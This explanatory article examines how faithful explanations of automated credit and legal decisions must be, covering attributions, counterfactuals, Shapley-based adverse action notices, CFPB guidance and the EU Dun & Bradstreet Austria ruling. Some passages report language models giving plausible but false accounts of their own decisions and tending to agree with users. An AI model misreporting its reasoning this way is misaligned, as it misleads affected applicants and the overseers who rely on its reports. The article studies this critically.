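# AI explanations in law and other high-stakes settings: how accurate they must be

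## What an explanation of an AI decision is and what makes it accurate

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a system produced a particular output or action. It may come from a person, a separate software tool or the system itself. Lenders, courts, hospitals, employers and carmakers use software that scores people, sorts them or operates around them. When the result deprives someone of a loan, a job, their liberty or their health, that person usually wants to know why, and a court or regulator may too.

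People base other decisions on the explanation. Someone refused a loan uses it to decide whether to appeal and on what ground. A court may use it to reach a verdict, a regulator to set a fine, and a doctor to continue or stop a treatment. Engineers use it to decide which part of a system to repair. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of a developer who uses an explanation to find the misleading input behind an error. If the explanation misdescribes the model, the developer corrects the wrong thing and the error remains.

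### One refusal, four explanations

A hypothetical lender scores applicants with a model that has three inputs. The score is the applicant's annual income in thousands of dollars, plus 2 points for each year in the current job, minus 10 points for each missed payment on the credit file. The lender approves applicants who score 50 or above. One applicant earns $52,000, has held her job for three years and has two missed payments. Her score is 52 + 6 − 20 = 38, so the lender refuses her.

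The formula is already an explanation. The applicant can use it to redo the sum and to work out what any other applicant would have scored. Researchers call a model interpretable when it is simple enough that its own calculation can serve as an explanation.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. Whoever computes it has to choose a point of comparison, here a typical approved applicant:

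| Input | Refused applicant | Typical approved applicant | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $52,000 | $56,000 | −4 |
| Years in current job | 3 | 5 | −4 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | −20 |
| Score | 38 | 66 | −28 |

Missed payments account for 20 of the 28 points. Each input's contribution depends on who the applicant is compared with. If the refused applicant is compared with someone who only just passed, with an income of $46,000, two years in the job and a clean file, her income counts 6 points in her favour, though the model and the decision are the same. Subtraction works here because the formula only adds and subtracts. When inputs interact, analysts often use Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every possible order of changing the inputs.

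A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the result. With no missed payments on file, she would have scored 58, and the lender would have approved the loan. An income of $64,000 would also have been enough. With only one fewer missed payment, she would have scored 48 and still been refused. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explanations of this kind for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a loan applicant refused on an income of £30,000 a year learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. Because several counterfactuals are usually true and the smallest change may be one the person cannot make, they recommend offering a varied set.

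For the fourth explanation, suppose the lender gives the formula and the file to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and asks it to decide and state its reasons. It applies the formula correctly, refuses the loan and writes: "We could not approve your application because your income is modest and you have been in your current job for only a short time." A self-explanation is an account that a language model gives, in words, of its own output or action.

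Few lenders' models are this short. When nobody can read the model directly, a separate method has to produce the explanation after the decision. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation. Most of the feature attributions and counterfactuals that people receive are post-hoc.

### Faithful, plausible, right

The language model's sentence is false, although it sounds like something a loan officer would write. It leaves out the missed payments, the one input that decided the case. If the applicant had the income and job tenure of the typical approved applicant, her score would rise to 46, and she would still be refused.

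The plausibility of an explanation is how convincing it is to a human reader, and its faithfulness is how accurately it represents what produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending along with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case there, since legal consequences follow from it.

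Neither property depends on whether the decision was right. In the example so far the refusal was correct by the lender's own rule, and a false explanation came with it. Now suppose that the two missed payments belong to another person of the same name, whose records the credit bureau mixed up with hers. Her true score is 58 and the refusal is a mistake. The table and the counterfactuals are as faithful as before, because they describe what the model did with the file it had. They are also what lets her find the mistake: she reads "missed payments", knows that she never missed one, and disputes the record. The sentence about her income and her job gives her nothing to check. ("Right" has other senses too. She might have repaid despite a low score, and a lender can follow its rule exactly and still break the law.)

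Readers cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so asking people to rate explanations measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, yet every highlight would misreport what the model had relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation method will ever be faithful on all inputs, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of case.

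Such mismatches occur in working systems. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model, computed feature attributions for its predictions, and gave the top four to a small language model to put into plain prose. In the case they audited, an applicant with an income of $92,000 requested a loan of the same amount, and the credit model predicted a 94% chance of default. The size of the loan had by far the largest attribution, but the generated text didn't mention it. The text also listed the applicant's age, income and purpose as reasons for concern, although the attributions showed that all three lowered the predicted risk. A single case can't establish a failure rate, and the attributions were themselves estimates, which two standard methods ranked differently. But the case does show that a language model given the correct reasons may still report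 them incorrectly.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) examined self-explanations from three small open language models that estimated whether borrowers on the platform LendingClub would repay. When asked whether a borrower's ratio of debt to income counts for or against repayment, all three models answered against. Attributions computed for one of them, Gemma-2-9B, showed the opposite at high ratios, where more debt raised its estimate of repayment. The question was about the ratio in general, not any single loan, so the answer may reflect common knowledge about credit more than an attempt to describe the model's own behaviour. A lender that copied the answer into a refusal letter would still have misinformed the borrower.

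Researchers understand fairly well why language models' explanations of their own answers convince people. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers train the models to be coherent and helpful, and that the models tend to agree with whoever is asking. It cites experiments in which people found these self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

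### Calculation, data and procedure

An explanation of the refusal can describe the model's calculation, including its inputs, weights and threshold. It can describe the data, such as two missed payments supplied by a named credit bureau on a certain date. Or it can describe the human procedure around the model, such as who set the threshold at 50, whether a loan officer looked at the file, and who can reverse the result. In *What goes into an explanation?*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes similar distinctions. Its six types of explanation include a "rationale" explanation, which helps a person argue that the reasoning was flawed, a "data" explanation, which helps them show that an input was incorrect or missing, and a "responsibility" explanation, which identifies whom to ask for a human review.

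An explanation can be accurate about the calculation, the data or the procedure and still be wrong about the other two. A lender, for example, could print the formula correctly but say that an officer had reviewed the application when the officer had clicked through it in two seconds. Checking each part also takes different evidence: a rerun of the model for the calculation, a comparison of the file with its sources for the data, and logs and testimony for the procedure.

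Data errors can be common when a model takes many inputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, so if the people filling in the forms mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error.

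An explanation that covers only a model's calculation can also omit a reason contained in its input data. One input to Pratama and Tseng's credit model was a loan grade from A to G, which already took account of earlier defaults. The model relied on the grade, and the separate entry for earlier defaults ranked sixteenth out of seventeen in importance. Pratama and Tseng note that attributing a result to a feature does not mean attributing it to a cause. A letter based on these attributions would cite the grade but not the defaults behind it, so it could describe the model accurately and still mislead the applicant about the decision.

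### Who explains, and with what interest

The company that developed the model knows the most about it and often has reason to disclose little. According to Wachter and colleagues, the usual reasons are to protect trade secrets, to protect the privacy of other people in the data, and to keep applicants from learning how to game the system. Rudin adds that a firm that charges for each prediction could lose its business if customers learned that a three-line formula works as well.

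The company that uses the model, here the lender, normally writes to the person affected, and it wants few disputes and no lawsuits. Different post-hoc methods and comparison points yield different reasons for the same decision, so the lender can choose which to give. Shanklin and colleagues, drawing on earlier legal scholarship, warn that providers can pick the explanations that are hardest to contest. For example, a lender that named income instead of missed payments would hear from fewer applicants with errors in their files.

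In litigation, the explanation may come from an expert witness, who is usually paid by one side and sometimes has no access to the model. A language model explaining itself has no stake comparable to a litigant's, but its training has favoured text that people like to read, and the company that deploys it chooses its instructions.

### Why opaque models made the question pressing

Anyone can redo the sum on a printed scorecard, so people rarely argue about whether an explanation of its result is faithful. They argue about faithfulness when the model is opaque, which according to Rudin can mean either that it is too complicated for a human to follow or that its owner keeps it secret. A court can order an owner to disclose a secret formula, but a large neural network would still be unreadable after disclosure.

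Rudin advises using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of post-hoc explanations. By explanation she means a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The imitation cannot always agree with the original, because if it did, it could replace it. If the two agree in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is. Even if the results always matched, the imitation might reach them through different inputs, for instance by using race where the original used age and criminal record. This argument is strong against imitation models but weaker against counterfactual explanations, such as "With no missed payments you would have been approved." That is a single claim about a single file, and anyone able to run the model can test it, however complex the model is.

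Rudin also denies that accuracy generally requires opacity, and evidence from lending supports her. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that in a 2018 contest held by the credit-scoring company FICO, a model made of two rules with three conditions each predicted repayment with 72% accuracy, while the best model of any kind reached about 74%. A readable additive model described in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reached 73.8% on FICO's data, and none of the models its developers compared it with did better. Both results concern well-organized tables of credit records, a kind of data on which Rudin expects simple models to be about as accurate as complex ones. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that the claim that a model is interpretable must itself be tested.

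*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) is an early statement of what the law would need from opaque systems. The group, convened at Harvard and made up of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, looked at when American law demands reasons from people. The law doesn't always require them. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to explain its verdict, and under strict liability a manufacturer's reasons for a design don't matter. The information people want varies less. They ask for the main factors, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases came out differently.

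The group argued that answering those questions does not require following a system's inner workings, any more than questioning a witness requires tracing signals through neurons. An investigator can change one input, such as the applicant's race, and run the system again to see whether the result changes, without exposing the owner's trade secrets. Because the explanation is separate from the system, one can also measure how often the two agree, both on the actual file and on slightly altered versions of it. A regulator could require agreement in a stated share of cases. The group concluded that AI systems should for now meet the same standard of explanation as humans, provided the systems are designed to keep their inputs and intermediate steps. Software does not keep these automatically, as a person retains some memory of a decision.

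The group thought machines might even have an advantage here, because a stored calculation is free of the biases that distort people's recollections. That is true of replaying the calculation, but a model's explanation of itself is newly generated text, and the internal record that might confirm it is very hard to read. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers do not know precisely why their models make the choices they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, which makes it harder to assign liability for harm. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, has made progress, but according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), its methods still cannot fully explain many behaviours and are hard to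 apply to the largest models.

It is still possible to change the inputs and run the system again when the system is a language model, but this can take many runs. AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 to compute attributions for one loan with 21 inputs. Those inputs were already listed separately. Doshi-Velez and colleagues had earlier noted that the task is harder when the system takes in pixels, sensor readings or clinical notes, because someone must first translate these into terms that a person could dispute.

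## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending, and in 1976 it added a duty to tell refused applicants why. Lenders do this in an adverse action notice, which they must give when they refuse an application, close an account, worsen the terms of an existing loan or decline to raise a credit limit. Unlike the European rules on automated credit scoring, the duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

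The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and interprets. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a policy statement for enforcement agencies, gives two main purposes for the notice. It discourages discrimination, because lenders know they must explain their decisions, and it tells applicants the reasons so that they can improve their credit or get mistakes corrected. A lender can defeat the first purpose by giving a false but innocent-sounding reason, and the second by giving a true reason that doesn't help the applicant.

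### Principal reasons

Regulation B requires a lender to state the specific "principal reason(s)" for its decision. A lender may not simply write that the applicant missed the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The CFPB's official comments on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, add that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored, and it must name every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see what that factor has to do with repaying a loan. The comments give the age of a car as an example.

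The reasons must also come from the stage at which the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring model but a loan officer refuses her, the lender must take the reasons from what the officer reviewed, even if the model had scored the same facts. If the lender automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy. Listing the key factors behind a credit score does not meet the requirement either, because they explain the low score rather than the lender's decision to refuse the loan.

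The comments otherwise require little of lenders. A lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Regulation B sets no number of reasons, although the comments advise that more than four are unlikely to help. The hypothetical applicant with two missed payments could therefore receive a notice that lists only "missed payments". That would be accurate and enough to expose a mix-up in the records, but she would not learn how many of the missed payments contributed to the refusal.

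The comments describe two acceptable methods for selecting reasons. In the first, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. In the second, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average for all applicants instead. Lenders may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one.

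### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

The CFPB's 2022 circular, a policy statement, applied these rules to models too complex to understand. A lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own methods is no defence. In a note, the CFPB said it expected lenders to be able to validate post-hoc explanations, since these only approximate the model, and warned that this might not be possible with less interpretable models.

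A second circular, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), concerned the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. Lenders using AI cannot rely on the checklist when it omits the true reason. For instance, if a model refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents that it withdrew that day, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The bureau gave its reasons in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and lowered the cost of compliance, it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require, and it thought that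 nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It also said that much of its past guidance went beyond the law, but it identified no error in either circular on credit notices and described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

The circulars interpreted an existing duty, so withdrawing them did not end it. Shanklin and colleagues likewise find that the withdrawal did not change the statute or the official comments. Lenders now have less reason to fear action by the CFPB, and they are no longer subject to the clearest federal statement that they must validate post-hoc explanations. But it is hard to see how a lender could know, without some such validation, that its reasons "accurately describe" the factors a model scored.

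The CFPB changed Regulation B in a final rule published on 22 April 2026, with an effective date of 21 July, according to the Government Accountability Office's report *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effects even if the lender did not intend them. The notice requirement remains, and the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still lists it among the regulation's subjects. The ban on treating applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic also remains. A lender could hide such treatment behind a false reason, so without the effects test it matters more whether stated reasons are true. A separate rule of 1 May 2026 dropped reasons for denial from the data that small-business lenders must collect and report, which would have allowed comparisons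 across lenders.

The April rule is in litigation. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a suit on 29 October. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts it as the second such case. The plaintiffs challenge three changes, including the end of the effects test, and none of the three concerns the notice.

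When the CFPB withdrew its guidance, it pointed out that other federal agencies and the states can enforce much of the same law. States can also pass their own laws, such as Colorado's SB 26-189 on automated decisions, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Shapley values and the Wells Fargo procedure

Both methods in the official comments assume that a model scores each factor separately. In many machine-learning models, however, the effect of one factor depends on another. High card balances might matter much less for someone with a long credit history than for someone with a short one. Card balances then have no separate score to compare with an average. Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure based on the Shapley value for such models in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). The bank later filed a patent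 application for the procedure.

One way to explain a refusal starts with a reference applicant whom the model approves and changes her factors one at a time to those of the refused applicant. Each factor's contribution is the change in the score when that factor is changed. The contributions add up to the whole difference between the two applicants' scores, because each step starts where the last one ended. If the factors interact, however, a factor's contribution depends on the order of the changes. Its Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

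To write this as a formula, let v(S) be the score when the factors in the set S have the refused applicant's values and the others have the reference applicant's. With m factors there are m! orders. Factor i comes directly after exactly the factors in S in |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! of them, since those before it can come in any order and so can those after it. Its Shapley value is therefore

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

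where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that only this average meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole difference. Two factors that have the same effect in every combination must get the same share, and a factor that never affects the score must get nothing. If the score is a sum of two parts, each factor's share must be the sum of its shares in the parts. The proof uses the fact that any score can be written as a sum of parts, each of which appears only when every factor in some group has switched. The conditions require each part to be split equally among the factors in its group, and adding up these splits determines every share.

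In Wells Fargo's procedure, as Shanklin and colleagues describe it, a model predicts each applicant's probability of default, and the bank refuses applicants above a limit. The analyst converts the probability to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. A higher number is worse for the applicant. She groups related inputs into factors that a customer could understand. For example, several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history". She then chooses an approved reference profile, computes each factor's Shapley value against it, and lists the factors that have the largest values in the notice to the applicant.

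Grouping 21 inputs into ten factors makes the calculation manageable by cutting the number of combinations to score from about two million to 1,024. But grouping can also change the reasons given for a refusal. Suppose credit history as a single factor accounts for 3 points and recent loan applications for 2. If the lender splits credit history into two factors worth 1.5 points each, recent applications become the main reason, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

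Some of the combinations describe people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with the reference applicant's 25 years of credit history. The model's score for such a person may mean very little.

### When the notice omits the most useful corrections

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case in which the procedure gives an applicant poor guidance. She has a short credit history and high utilization (she uses much of her available credit). Together these raise her log-odds of default by 4, but either one alone adds nothing. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

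In half of all orders, her credit history switches before her utilization. Switching her credit history then changes nothing, and switching her utilization accounts for the full 4. In the other half, her utilization switches first and her credit history accounts for the full 4. Each therefore has a Shapley value of 2.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if she corrects this factor alone |
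|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the omitted factors would help the applicant more than correcting either of the named ones. If she were over the lender's limit by 3.5, she could get the loan by correcting her utilization alone, but not by correcting only one of the named factors. And if a bank had misreported her utilization, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

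Ranking factors by the last column instead would not solve the problem. The notice would name credit history and utilization, but correcting both would lower her log-odds by only 4, because correcting either one removes their whole joint effect. Correcting the two factors with the highest Shapley values would lower them by 5.5. The best pair to correct is late payments and either credit history or utilization, which would lower them by 7. Shanklin and colleagues describe the opposite case, a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both would score zero for the penalty in a ranking by single corrections, while their Shapley values would each include a share of it.

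The official comments do not settle which ranking is right, because they require the principal reasons without defining how to divide a joint effect. A notice also contains no amounts, so nothing in it has to add up to a total. The Shapley ranking makes sense if a principal reason is a factor that accounts for a large share of the gap. It makes less sense if the notice is meant to help people find errors and improve their credit, as Congress intended. The example shows that the two aims can conflict, but not how often they do in real lending.

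### Choosing the reference applicant

Every figure in that table also depends on the reference applicant, as it did for the hypothetical lender with the three-input formula, where no factors interact. Suppose the same refused applicant, with an income of $52,000, three years in the job and two missed payments, could be compared with any of three references. The first is the average for applicants who barely pass, which is $46,000, two years and a clean file. The second is the average for all applicants, which is $64,000 (raised by a few very high earners), four years and one missed payment. The third is a strong profile with $80,000, eight years and a clean file.

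| Compared with | Income | Years in job | Missed payments | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who barely pass | +6 | +2 | −20 | Missed payments |
| All applicants | −12 | −2 | −10 | Income |
| A strong profile | −28 | −10 | −20 | Income |

The first two rows show the two methods that the official comments approve. For the same refusal by the same model, one method ranks missed payments first and the other ranks income first. A lender that gives only one reason could use either method and cite the comments in support. Its choice could determine whether the applicant checks her credit file or contacts her employer.

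Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the pass mark. The notice explains why the lender refused the application, so the applicant needs to know where she fell short of qualifying rather than of being an excellent customer. The first method in the comments fits this reasoning. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, such as the point on the boundary between approval and refusal closest to the applicant, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every input. Few applicants are that strong on every input, so a comparison with this profile can identify shortfalls that many approved customers share.

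The argument for a reference near the pass mark seems right for a notice that is supposed to help the applicant. It still leaves some choice of reference, because applicants can barely pass in many ways, some with high incomes and poor credit records and others with low incomes and good ones.

### Three tests of faithfulness that disagree

The 2022 circular expected lenders to validate their explanations, which requires a test. Researchers have proposed many tests, and Shanklin and colleagues show that three common ones can rank the same explanations in different orders. All three use the model's score s(x) for the input x, where a higher score means stronger support for the decision.

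Infidelity measures how far a feature attribution is from correctly predicting changes in a model's score. The tester subtracts random amounts I from the input x, then predicts the drop in the score s by multiplying each feature's attribution in φ by the amount subtracted from that feature and adding up the results. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²], so lower is better.

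The other two test a list of inputs, R, such as the reasons in a notice. To measure sufficiency, the tester keeps the listed inputs, removes the rest or resets them to a baseline, and records how far the score falls. A small fall is good because it means the listed inputs support the decision on their own. To measure comprehensiveness, the tester removes the listed inputs and keeps the rest. A large fall is then good because it means the decision depended on the listed inputs.

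The two list tests give different results for the applicant whose four factors raise her log-odds by 9.5 in total, with the approved profile as the baseline. Sufficiency is tested by keeping her values for the listed factors and resetting the rest. If late payments and inquiries are kept, the total falls by 4, to 5.5, which is the smallest fall for any pair. Comprehensiveness is tested by resetting the listed factors instead. Resetting late payments and inquiries lowers the total by 5.5, but resetting late payments and utilization lowers it by 7, leaving only the 2.5 from inquiries. The notice that the Wells Fargo procedure would send therefore scores better on sufficiency, while one that mentions utilization or credit history scores better on comprehensiveness.

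To set all three tests against each other, Shanklin and colleagues use a model with four inputs and a score of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations give the inputs different attributions, and the two list tests use the two highest in each:

| Attributions | Two highest inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
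|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each test. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing each input on its own, so its infidelity is zero. But the first input affects the score only in combination with other inputs. When the model has only the first and second inputs, the score is 1 out of 20, so the first explanation is the worst of the three on sufficiency.

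Shanklin and colleagues argue that the three tests check different claims, rather than measuring the same quantity with different accuracy. They rebuilt eight published tests out of the same three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. "Late payments and inquiries" could mean that these factors were enough for a refusal, or that without them the lender would have decided differently. Both claims are about the model's behaviour, and one can be true while the other is false.

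The Wells Fargo procedure also has an implicit test. For notices of a fixed length, it gives the same ranking as the correlation between how far the score falls when a group of factors moves to the reference values and the share of the notice's reasons that the group contains. This shows a lender or an auditor which choices they would have to defend, though it does not justify the procedure. Shanklin and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a faithfulness result also report these choices and the reasons for them.

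It seems that regulators should at least require lenders to choose a faithfulness test for their explanations before seeing the results. If a lender can choose the test afterward, a pass is very weak evidence that the explanations are faithful.

### Commercial tools and hidden assumptions

Many lenders would buy explanation software instead of building it. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), by the nonprofit research group FinRegLab and the Stanford economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tested tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, on credit models of differing complexity. It assessed whether the features a tool identified were related to the model's refusals, whether different tools agreed, and whether the reasons could help an applicant win approval later. The third criterion goes beyond faithfulness, since a tool can describe a model accurately without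 helping the applicant. The tools varied in quality, and none was best on every test.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan explain why this happens in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). Both kinds of explanation select a few features and omit the rest, and both are useful only if certain assumptions about the world outside the model are true. One assumption is that a person can change one feature without affecting the others. The hypothetical applicant needed an income of $64,000 to pass. If she earns that much by moving to a new employer, she loses the 6 points for her three years in the old job, scores 44 and is refused again.

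A second assumption is that one can compare features by their distribution in the lender's data. A computer can treat $5,000 of income and one year of employment as steps of equal size, but the data contain nothing about which is harder for a given person to achieve. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also question the assumption that features matter only to the decision at hand, since a step that improves someone's credit score may make other parts of her life worse. The advice can also become outdated. If the lender raises its pass mark from 50 to 55 while an applicant is paying off her debts, she may do everything the first notice implied and still fail.

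Two further assumptions concern the form of the model. The first is that increasing a favorable factor always raises the score. If it doesn't, an applicant who goes further than the notice suggested may do worse. The second is that the lender only approves or refuses. If the lender also sets the interest rate, an explanation of the yes-or-no decision fits poorly, because an applicant who qualifies may get an expensive loan.

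A lender could deal with some of this by asking applicants what they are able to change, or by disclosing more of the model. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out that asking applicants requires more personal information, and that disclosure conflicts with the lender's wish to keep the model secret. A lender can currently choose the true reasons that suit its own interests, without deliberately manipulating attributions in the ways researchers have demonstrated. The applicant would need to run the model to find out whether a different reason should have come first.

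## The Vienna credit score and the right to an explanation in Europe

In the European Union, the right to reasons for a refusal of credit comes mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost anyone who processes personal data, so it covers phone companies and employers as well as banks. The leading case on explanations is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began with a phone contract for €10 a month.

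### A phone contract and "equal weighting"

An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a woman identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then named Bisnode, had carried out the assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The bureau challenged the order in court, arguing that everything it had not already told her was a trade secret.

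In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the bureau, finding that CK could not tell from the bureau's information how it had arrived at her score. The bureau had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". If a score adds up points for age, address and so on, equal weighting means that her address counted as much as her age. She would still not know whether she had received many points for her address or none.

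The information also seemed false. It included a score indicating that CK had very good credit, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

CK now had a final judgment but no explanation. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city refused on the ground that the bureau had done enough, although it had told her nothing new since losing. She sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court then had to decide exactly what the bureau must disclose, and it appointed an expert, who listed this minimum:

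- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a range of ages that all earn the same points

The expert wanted the bureau to add a list of scores from the six months before and six months after CK's, all produced by the same calculation rule, so that she could check these disclosures. The list would contain other people's data.

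The hypothetical lender with the three-input formula shows why the expert wanted the list. The refused applicant, with an income of $52,000 and two missed payments, scored 38. Suppose the lender wants to hide that it counts years in the job, and tells her that the score is income in thousands minus 7 points for each missed payment. She calculates 52 − 14 = 38 and concludes that the explanation is true. She would need another applicant's record to discover that it is false. An applicant with an income of $46,000, two years in the job and no missed payments scored 50, but the false formula gives 46.

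In February 2022 the Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts. It asked, among other things, whether information counts as "meaningful" only if the person can use it to check whether the decision was really made as described. The Vienna court reasoned that without such a check, any company could supply incorrect information and the right would be useless.

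### The dispute over whether the right existed

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Decisions are exempt if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people see the data held about them. Where a decision falls under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

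Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. It is mentioned only in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which can guide interpretation but is not binding by itself. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* (2017), pointing out that legislators had left the right out of the binding text. They also noted that the phrase about the logic involved appears in the rules on notices that companies give when they collect data. No decision has been made at that point, so in their view the phrase could only mean a general description of the system. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only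 if it helps people exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

Credit bureaus raised a further problem because they don't grant or refuse credit themselves. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a guest comment by the lawyer Beata Hubrig, describes how a refused customer in Germany could be sent back and forth between the bank and the bureau (Hubrig, 2026). The bank blamed the score from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau, and SCHUFA answered that it only supplied a probability and the bank decided. SCHUFA gave one woman who was refused a loan only her score and general information about the calculation, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Schufa score must not be decisive for creditworthiness*. In her case, C-634/21, the Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on the score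 in deciding whether to deal with someone. Without that rule, the bank would have to provide an explanation it couldn't give, because only the bureau knew the method.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice decided CK's case on 27 February 2025 and settled the 2017 dispute largely in Selbst and Powles's favour. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation, both of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. It reasoned that people cannot effectively use their right to contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

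The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible description of how credit scoring usually works would not be enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining this. The CFPB took the same position on American lenders in its 2022 circular, since withdrawn.

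The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. A company therefore cannot satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail. The Court suggested, as an example, that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

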